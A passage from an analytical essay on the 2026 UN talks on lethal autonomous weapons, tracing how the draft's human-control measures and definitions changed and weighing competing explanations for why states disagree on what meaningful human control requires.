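The number of engagements was one such item. In August the chair suggested deleting it, arguing that the measure already limited the scale of the operation. Czechia supported the deletion because a defensive system facing many incoming threats may have to fire many times within seconds. Türkiye said that nobody could sensibly fix a number in advance for several platforms working together. Italy thought that a cap per system might lead armies to field more systems. On the other side, Egypt valued the number as one of the few safeguards in the text that anyone could count and verify. Ireland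 valued it as one of the text's few concrete limits on how long a weapon goes on acting after a human decision. Stop Killer Robots doubted that a weapon with no limit at all could be lawful.

Both groups have a point, but about different weapons. A cap of three would endanger a ship under attack by ten missiles, but for a pair of radar-hunting munitions it would make planners check whether they had assessed every strike they were about to allow. A text covering both weapons could let the number vary with the task, but the delegates who opposed the item would not accept it as a standard requirement.

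The measure on modified parameters changed in smaller steps. Earlier wording applied only while the weapon was active in an operational context. The chair removed this qualifier in August because a weapon that alters its own targets is a problem at any time. Türkiye asked to restore it, since a weapon under electronic attack might need to defend itself or finish its mission without contacting anyone. Türkiye could also accept a rule requiring a person to approve the later use of a modified weapon rather than each modification. New Zealand wanted to replace "substantially" modified with "materially" modified, so that the rule would cover a small change with a serious effect. For example, a munition that widened its frequency range by a few per cent might begin to match an airport's radar.

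### The last two days

In den Bosch presented a revised draft on the morning of 3 September. He had deleted paragraph 34 of the July draft, which covered manufacture and transfer. Under the December version of that paragraph, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. They could keep, acquire or transfer only the minimum needed for training and for developing countermeasures. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, and In den Bosch thought "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. He expected the subject to return if states negotiated an instrument.

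Nothing replaced the deleted paragraph, and the next one, which requires states to use the weapons in accordance with the law, became paragraph 34. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia would have liked the text to address transfers and the risk of weapons ending up in the wrong hands. Without the paragraph, the text has a ban on using a certain kind of weapon but no corresponding provision on building or selling it, although governments' existing legal obligations still apply.

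The revised draft made several other changes:

- It took its description of the applicable law from the CCW's preamble, which refers to the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict. The United States had suggested this phrase.
- It split one of the measures in two. The rule on modified parameters moved from (c) to (d), so the split was in one of the two measures before it.
- It used New Zealand's "material" in place of "substantial" throughout.
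- It no longer required that people understand the weapons, only that they can understand them, because the chair considered actual understanding difficult to ensure.

The last change makes the September wording differ from the other lists. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Article 36 and Kwik all want the person who uses the weapon to know how it behaves. A state can meet the September wording with a clear manual and a sensible interface, even if the officer who orders the launch has never looked at either.

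First reactions were mostly favourable. Switzerland and Belgium called the draft the minimum they could accept and warned against further cuts. South Korea was ready to adopt it without changes. The United States thought the main remaining task was to make sure that anything the text presented as law was actually law.

On 3 September the chair kept the disputed terms about predictability and explainability, with added clarifications, because many delegations valued them, but they were later cut and did not appear in the final report. Human Rights Watch says the text lost predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, the reference to ethical considerations, and all references to design and development. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions.

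The chair dates the adoption to Friday 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. The two dates are compatible because In den Bosch had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that treats a meeting running past midnight as still on its last official day. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement that Saturday, before the text was public, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

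### The wording that governments accepted

The adopted report requires "control and human judgement", no longer qualified by "context-appropriate". The words follow the order that the chair, In den Bosch, proposed in August, so "human" modifies only "judgement". Human Rights Watch describes the report as affirming that human control and judgement are necessary, which is a reasonable reading of the whole but does not reflect the word order that delegates had argued about. In den Bosch also puts control first when he gives the phrase, and adds that the text specifies how people exercise both. Anyone who wants to show that the control must be human has to rely on that specification.

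The purpose of the requirement also became narrower. In December, the purpose of judgement and control was compliance with "international law, in particular IHL". The chair describes the final version as referring to international law applicable in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch objects that this covers only IHL, but it may be slightly broader, because human rights law also applies in armed conflict, as Portugal pointed out during the debate. The final wording clearly excludes peacetime police operations, where the ICRC fears that weapons designed for war will be used.

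Paragraph numbers changed in almost every version of the text, so they are an unreliable way to trace a provision. The measures were paragraph 7 of the third section in December, 36 in July, 38 in the chair's August suggestions, 37 on 3 September and 36 again in the text before delegates on 4 September. A statement made in the summer about "paragraph 36" may therefore refer to the general requirement, the measures or both.

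### Which weapons the measures cover

The measures apply only to weapons that fit the characterization in paragraph 25. In December, that paragraph described a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Deciding what to exclude was more difficult, but delegates broadly agreed to exclude a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets.

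Norway gave examples of what it understood by a specific target or group. An enemy vehicle with a known number plate is a specific target, and a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group. Three named enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield are not a specific group, and a weapon sent to find them would still count as autonomous.

Brazil wanted to narrow the exclusion further, so that the rules would still cover a weapon whose commander picks the target without knowing when or where the weapon will reach it. The chair suggested excluding a weapon only if people also determine the moment of engagement. Israel objected that the important decision is the choice of target, which a human has already made. China noted that even some weapons from the First World War wait for the target to trigger them, so requiring people to determine the moment would bring many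 simple weapons under the rules. Britain proposed replacing "moment" with "circumstances", and the United States proposed "timing of attack". Singapore answered that people can anticipate the circumstances of an attack but can't determine them.

Before the adoption, In den Bosch put an interpretation on record, which appears in the United Nations transcript for 4 September. The characterization depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. A specific group is one that the personnel have identified, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and leave the system to find objects in it, the system counts as autonomous. The radar-hunting munition clearly counts as autonomous under this interpretation, because its crew specifies a type of radar.

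### The measures beside Kwik's facets

The table groups the criteria in the December draft under the facets from *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. The placements are inferences from Kwik's definitions, and some measures belong in more than one row.

| Kwik's facet | December 2025 draft | Changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Testing, guidance and training, so that people understand the weapon's capabilities, limits and effects | From "understood" to "can be understood" on 3 September; explainability and traceability added by July, gone from the final report |
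| Weaponeering | A human assesses the legal obligations within a responsible chain of command | Ethical considerations gone from the final report |
| System control | Limits on types of target; no significant change of mission parameters without a human; only "military objects" | "Military objects" gone by June; the rule on parameters covers "material" changes and is measure (d) |
| Operational control | Limits on duration, area and number of engagements; a defined perimeter | Perimeter gone by June; chair proposed deleting the number of engagements in August |
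| Linked control | Timely deactivation, and/or self-destruction or a similar mechanism | Still in the July draft, as the ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon |
| Predictability | People can adequately anticipate the effects; no use if they cannot anticipate and limit them as IHL requires | Predictability and reliability added by July, gone from the final report |
| Accountability | Individual accountability, and investigation of incidents that may involve violations | Reworded on 3 September to allow for differing national obligations |

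Every facet has at least one counterpart in the December draft, so governments and researchers were working with much the same ideas. The match is weakest for awareness, because the draft has no separate measure for understanding the place of use or how the weapon will react to it. A commander could hardly anticipate the effects of an attack without that knowledge, but readers have to infer this because the draft does not state it.

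The draft's requirements for weaponeering are also weaker than Kwik's. The draft has a human assess whether an attack would be lawful, but does not require the commander to consider rejecting the autonomous weapon or to compare it with an alternative, though IHL's rule on precautions already requires some comparison of available means. The draft calls for investigation after possible violations, whereas Kwik wants a check after every attack, including those that appear to have gone well.

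Kwik's framework shares some of these gaps. Neither the framework nor the governments' text bans weapons that target people, confines autonomous weapons to places without civilians, or sets a threshold for how much understanding is enough or how short a flight must be. The governments' text does include legal reviews, testing and measures against bias, which fall outside Kwik's facets because they happen before an operation.

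### Readings put on record

States agreed on the wording but not on what it commits them to. Türkiye joined the consensus on the basis of a detailed statement on 4 September, which included its reading that control and human judgement add no standard to existing IHL and do not require constant direct control. Türkiye reads "must" throughout the text as describing only the duties a state already has, and it does not accept that these duties are settled customary law binding on all states. It also holds that measure (d) permits autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters that a human has already authorized. It opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

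Türkiye's reading of measure (d) restores much of what the chair removed in August. Under this reading, a weapon may act on its own under jamming as long as someone set wide enough parameters beforehand. How much the measure restricts would then depend on how wide those parameters may be, which it does not specify.

A week later, at a meeting to prepare for the Review Conference, Russia said that each state should choose its own forms of control and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. On that view, the measures are suggestions, and a state that used none of them could still claim to exercise control.

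At the same meeting, Austria welcomed the agreement but said it remained well below expectations. It complained that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, to a three-year-old text. Austria did not think another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would resolve the issues still open after the final week.

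The ICRC had supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but had asked for two additions. These were its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, as a new paragraph 35 bis, and its proposed restriction of targets to military objectives by nature, as a new measure 36(b) bis. The changes that the chair presented on 3 September include neither. Human Rights Watch also wanted a ban on targeting people, but it urged the group to adopt the draft first and said the ban could wait for negotiations.

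### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements, without prejudice to the result of future discussions, and decide by consensus how to continue. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued jointly with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, went much further, calling for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument.

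The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Israel, the United States and Russia opposed the plan for binding rules. The seven countries' proposal failed for lack of consensus.

The dispute was partly over the verb in the mandate, because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". The conference settled on "develop", as its Swiss president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, used "elaborate" for the same task. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

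This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which was only to produce elements of an instrument. Nakamitsu called it a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible, though the UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate, and reminded governments that 163 states had supported negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

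The experts have until 2028 and can start from the September text. Governments accepted that text without prejudice to later talks, so any of them can still reopen the order of "control" and "human judgement", the status of the measures, or the deleted paragraph on manufacture and transfer.

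## Why the lists resist reconciliation

By 2022 governments had discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for about eight years without agreeing on what human control requires. Jonathan Kwik thinks the way people present their criteria is largely to blame. A rival explanation is that governments want different things and would keep disagreeing however well anyone organised the criteria.

### Two explanations

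Kwik's argument in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* has four steps:

1. People propose most criteria separately, without relating them to one another or to the order in which armed forces make decisions.
2. Criteria presented separately look more different than they are.
3. Much of the apparent disagreement is therefore not real.
4. A framework that groups and links the criteria should make agreement easier.

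Kwik says only that this may explain the lack of consensus, and also mentions conflicting political positions. The second step is well supported, since the 2016 lists from Article 36 and the ICRC look different but contain no outright conflict. The last step is weaker, because two governments that compare their criteria properly may find they disagree about more than they had thought.

If Kwik is right, most disputes in a negotiation over a single text should be about meaning, and clearer wording should end them. If interests are the cause, clearer wording may make a dispute worse, because a government that could accept a vague requirement now sees what it would have to give up.

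When the GGE's chair presented the first rolling text in August 2024, Minor (2024), writing for Article 36 in *No reason to delay negotiations*, said the text brought together points many states had agreed on for some time. That supports Kwik's belief in a common core. But if those states already agreed, something other than the lack of an organised list had kept them from a treaty.

### Which weapons the criteria are for

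Authors who have different weapons in mind can disagree even when their lists match. For example, a requirement that somebody can explain why the weapon struck is easy to meet for a landmine and very hard to meet for the AI-based weapons in Kwik's later book.

Better drafting can remove much of this obstacle, as it did in 2026. The chair had suggested describing autonomous weapons as systems that engage a target "with lethal force". According to a United Nations transcript for 1 September, Israel and Greece welcomed the addition. Belgium feared that it would exclude cyber weapons and weapons designed not to kill, and Denmark noted that the rules on means and methods of warfare do not mention lethality. Switzerland had proposed "with force", which Norway, Belgium and Canada could accept. Delegates also disagreed over whether the definition should say that the components operate together "to"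 identify and engage targets, as Israel preferred, or that they "can" do so. The final wording, "is capable of", is closer to "can".

The United States later said that the group had long been unable to agree on a definition. Agreement was probably easier to reach because the definition imposes no duties. As France pointed out on the first day of the session, it does not determine which prohibitions or restrictions apply to the weapons it covers. A government could therefore accept a broad definition and save its objections for the rules.

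### What the human is there to do

Lists also differ because their authors want a human involved for different reasons. Some want to ensure that attacks comply with the law, some want a moral agent to make the decision to kill, and armed forces also want a weapon that does what its commander intended. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, a policy note by the political scientist Ingvild Bode (2025), identifies five goals in the debate: keeping somebody accountable, correcting the system to improve its performance, acting as a fail-safe in an emergency, slowing decisions down, and protecting human dignity.

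One operator can't always serve all five goals. An operator who delays a shot at an incoming missile may prevent a mistake but also makes the ship easier to hit. Bode blames poor human control partly on the failure to specify these goals, and recommends assigning each to particular people across the system's life cycle.

For the radar-hunting munition, drafters could fairly easily make the joint force commander accountable and ask who acts as the fail-safe after launch. The answer would be nobody, because the munition has no link to its crew. Drafters could miss that gap if their list required only "human control".

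However, governments can still disagree about a purpose after it is written down. On 31 August 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, the Holy See told the GGE that it did not view the group's work solely in terms of compliance with IHL. It wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and also any whose use can be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life. The second prohibition would be far stricter than IHL, which permits some incidental deaths if they are not excessive. At the same meeting, Britain said that all the delegations were united on the importance and primacy of IHL. The two delegations had not misunderstood each other, so a better-organised list would not settle their difference. Each government has to decide whether it wants human control for moral reasons that go beyond the law.

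### Control that varies with context

Any fixed list will be too strict for some weapons and too lax for others. Britain argued in 2020, in a paper Kwik quotes, that the task and the environment should strongly affect how people exercise control. Human Rights Watch told the GGE's online consultations in May 2025 that populated areas heighten the risks, but it did not accept that autonomous weapons are therefore safe elsewhere. It also wanted people to exercise control at the time of the attack, because limits set long before may no longer fit.

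The best reply is to fix the result and let the means vary, as Amoroso and Tamburrini do with their if-then rules. For example, a treaty could say that if civilians might enter the search area, a munition without a live link may fly for no more than a set number of minutes. Lawyers can draft such a rule, but someone still has to decide how many minutes to allow.

If farm workers enter an otherwise empty area at random, on average once every ten hours, the chance that someone arrives during a 30-minute flight is about 5 per cent, and during a ten-minute flight just under 2 per cent. Good intelligence can supply these figures, but not the acceptable level of risk, which also depends on how much the attack matters. Bode suggests different risk thresholds for different contexts and applications, and acknowledges that setting them requires explicit ethical choices. Drafting can therefore solve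 part of the problem of context, but governments still have to agree on a threshold.

### Different legal starting points

Several governments with advanced militaries, including the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye, have not joined Additional Protocol I. Customary law still binds them, but governments disagree about what it contains, so one delegation may regard a criterion as a restatement of the law while another regards it as a new obligation.

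A government can accept a text without settling this question. Türkiye, for example, reads "must" as adding no duties and, in a United Nations transcript for 4 September 2026, calls the text a "technical reference". On that reading, the paragraph on legal reviews of weapons could require more of a party to the protocol than of Türkiye.

Drafters can add "in accordance with its existing obligations" to almost any criterion. This makes the criterion easier for governments to sign, but the same wording then gives them different duties because their existing obligations differ.

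The lists are harder to reconcile when governments reject any duty beyond existing law. Those governments can accept a criterion only if it adds nothing to that law, while campaigners for a treaty want criteria that go beyond it. Russia, which opposes new restrictions, told the Review Conference's preparatory committee in September that autonomous weapons have major advantages and could reduce the negative effects of their use, according to a United Nations transcript.

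Kwik proposes testing each part of his framework against IHL. The tests would show these governments which criteria go beyond existing law, and so which ones to reject.

Some criteria could still be adopted without new law, as interpretations of existing law. The United States wants the GGE to explain in more detail how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons, and a government that refuses new duties might accept a precise statement of those it already has. This would work for a rule about checking the target area before launch, which follows quite naturally from the duty to take precautions, but not for a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people, because existing law probably permits some of them.

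Governments also have commercial and military interests to protect, and objections based on those interests would remain even if everyone agreed on what "explainable" means. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities, or require anyone to share source code or training data. Yet an outside inspector could hardly confirm that a weapon's software is explainable without some access to it. India warned against stigmatising new technologies and noted that states face different security situations.

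### One objection is enough

In September 2025, Reaching Critical Will reported that 42 states supported negotiating on the basis of the chair's text. By August 2026, over 70 did, including 66 parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). When the final session opened on 31 August, Brazil, speaking for 39 parties including itself, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and Algeria did the same for the African parties.

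The text nevertheless became weaker that week. According to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, summarising a Washington Post report, the American and Russian delegations, each with about ten lawyers, worked in closed session for about 15 hours. Besides removing the references to predictability, reliability and ethics, they reportedly cut a provision for a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike.

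The account of that last deletion comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources. Given the number of lawyers, the two governments seem to have taken the wording very seriously, but the number is not enough to tell whether they wanted to avoid obligations or just to prevent misunderstandings.

Under the consensus rule, any deal is likely to include only what every government will accept, as AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* points out. Better wording can sometimes satisfy a reluctant government, but any government can still block a deal.

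Singapore gave the best defence of waiting for the reluctant governments, telling the preparatory committee that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and operating these weapons stayed out. South Africa and South Korea also wanted to keep the work within the CCW, partly to avoid splitting it among several forums.

Supporters of a treaty could take the subject to a forum that decides by majority, such as the UN General Assembly, where 163 states backed negotiations in October. A majority could adopt a much stricter list there, but a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. The choice between a strict list without the main military powers and a weaker one with them is political.

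### Standards that military practice sets

While diplomats discuss what control should mean, armed forces are already using weapons with automated and autonomous functions. Bode argues that this practice creates a social norm, an often unwritten understanding of what is appropriate, without anyone necessarily intending it. Over decades, states have designed and used systems that give people less and less control, and have come to treat that reduced control as sufficient.

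Bode's oldest evidence comes from air defence systems, which, by one estimate, 89 states operate. Designers began automating these systems in the 1960s because people reacted too slowly to low-flying missiles. On the French Crotale, for example, software detects and tracks targets, and the operator has limited time to override its choice of sensor.

Bode finds that operators of such systems may not know enough about the situation, may not understand how the system works, and often have only seconds to decide. The analysis draws on the downing of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and on two friendly fire cases during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

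The second group is loitering munitions, which at least 15 militaries have. Models intended for use against people can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. The area within range is about 79 square kilometres for the shortest-range models and 7,850 for the longest. Someone who launches the longest-range models may therefore know very little about where the strike will take place.

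Bode also thinks that many of these munitions have a latent ability to attack without human approval. One example is the Turkish Kargu-2. A UN panel said that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it autonomously in March 2020. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out the weapon's missions in full, but STM had earlier advertised both autonomous and manual modes.

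The third group is software that helps people choose targets. A person still makes the final decision, but may trust the software's suggestions too readily or have too little time to question them. Bode relies mainly on press and research reports about the American Project Maven and systems used in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

The evidence is stronger on how little control some operators have than on whether states consider that control adequate. Five accidents and friendly-fire cases show how control can fail, but not how often it does. Advertisements show what a company wants to sell, but not necessarily how an army uses it. An army may also keep a poor system because replacing it is expensive, even if it doesn't believe its operators have adequate control. Bode treats the reported cases of targeting software as representative, although journalists and researchers had good access to only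 a few of them.

Even so, the weapons states already use make the lists harder to reconcile. If a treaty required every operator to have time to deliberate, many of those 89 states might have to change or give up air defences they rely on. Horowitz and Scharre's method requires any definition to fit the weapons people already accept. Bode would reply that people may have accepted some of these weapons without ever deciding whether the operators had enough control.

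The United States and India both want governments to exchange information about their practice. The American delegation said such exchanges would directly inform a future instrument. The exchanges would help drafters write rules that armed forces can follow. But if drafters treated common practice as good practice, they would make the low standard Bode describes the official one.

### The 2026 negotiation as a test

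Kwik's explanation accounts for some of what happened in Geneva. Apart from the definition, the United States singled out the paragraphs on control and human judgement, which explain how the two concepts relate to each other and to the supporting measures. Kwik recommends much the same kind of explanation as a remedy for isolated criteria.

Uncertainty about what "predictability" means does not explain why the final report leaves it out. If that had been the objectors' only concern, the clarifications the chair added on 3 September should have helped. The objectors had also had all summer to study the terms reliability, predictability and traceability. Brazil complained afterwards that all three had been in every previous version of the text, although the December 2025 draft lacked them.

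Governments in Geneva opposed criteria they did not want, unlike most of the authors Kwik read. A scholar loses nothing by ignoring someone else's criterion, but a government has to consider whether the criterion will restrict its own weapons. A lack of objections in published statements is therefore poor evidence that governments would agree to a merged list.

The deleted terms described the weapon, while Kwik's facet concerns what the deployer can foresee. Part of the idea survived in the final text, which, according to the chair, still requires that the use and anticipated effects of autonomous weapons in different circumstances can be understood.

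A defender of Kwik could object that governments never negotiated from his framework. The chair's text listed measures without showing how one makes another possible. A causal diagram might well have helped delegates see why a commander needs test results, but it would not have given a government that did not want to be obliged to provide them any more reason to agree.

Lack of time is another possible explanation. The United States said the group had needed longer on several issues, such as when states should review modified weapons, and proposed subgroups for legal and technical questions. France also wanted experts to do more work on modified systems, testing and accountability. Mexico instead took the remaining differences as proof that governments already know what needs regulation and should start negotiating.

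The American argument deserves some suspicion, because a government that wants no new rules benefits from further discussion. It is still plausible on technical questions, because deciding how large a software change should trigger a new legal review requires expertise as well as political will.

Poor organisation seems to explain much of the disagreement among authors and some of that among governments, but interests and legal positions better explain the most important deletions. The next two years of talks will test this further. If the experts define predictability precisely and the objectors then accept it, Kwik's explanation will look stronger.

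### Vagueness that lets governments sign

Article 36 never intended the phrase "meaningful human control" to settle what control requires. Richard Moyes wrote in 2016 that the question was open and that the phrase therefore "represents a space for discussion and negotiation". A precise definition in 2013 would probably have driven away governments that were willing to discuss a principle. Kwik reports that the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and the UN's disarmament research institute both attribute the phrase's success to its intuitive appeal.

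The law of war also depends on open terms. No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths are "excessive" or which precautions are "feasible", yet commanders have to apply both words. A more precise rule would often be worse, because no single number could suit every attack.

Critics answer that an open term is useful only if somebody eventually defines it. The legal scholar Eric Jensen, whom Kwik quotes, thinks general statements about human control add little until states reach agreement or develop the law through practice. If governments leave the definition to practice, they may get the low standard Bode describes. Austria told the preparatory committee that many different national interpretations could undermine international law.

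Vagueness is worth keeping when it leaves a judgement to people who know the facts. With "timely" deactivation, for example, a reviewer can ask how quickly a particular weapon has to stop on a particular mission. "Control and human judgement" is vague in a more harmful way. One government can read it as requiring a person to exercise the control, while another can accept a timer as control, and the facts of a mission won't settle which reading is right.

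That ambiguity may still have been worth accepting to get the September text, a non-binding document that governments can revise. It would be a bigger problem in a treaty, because states with very different practices could all claim to comply.

Switzerland is open to combining legally binding elements with politically binding ones. Under that approach, drafters could put the criteria with an agreed meaning into a protocol and the disputed ones into a declaration, where governments could refine them later. But governments opposed to new law would want to put everything in the declaration.
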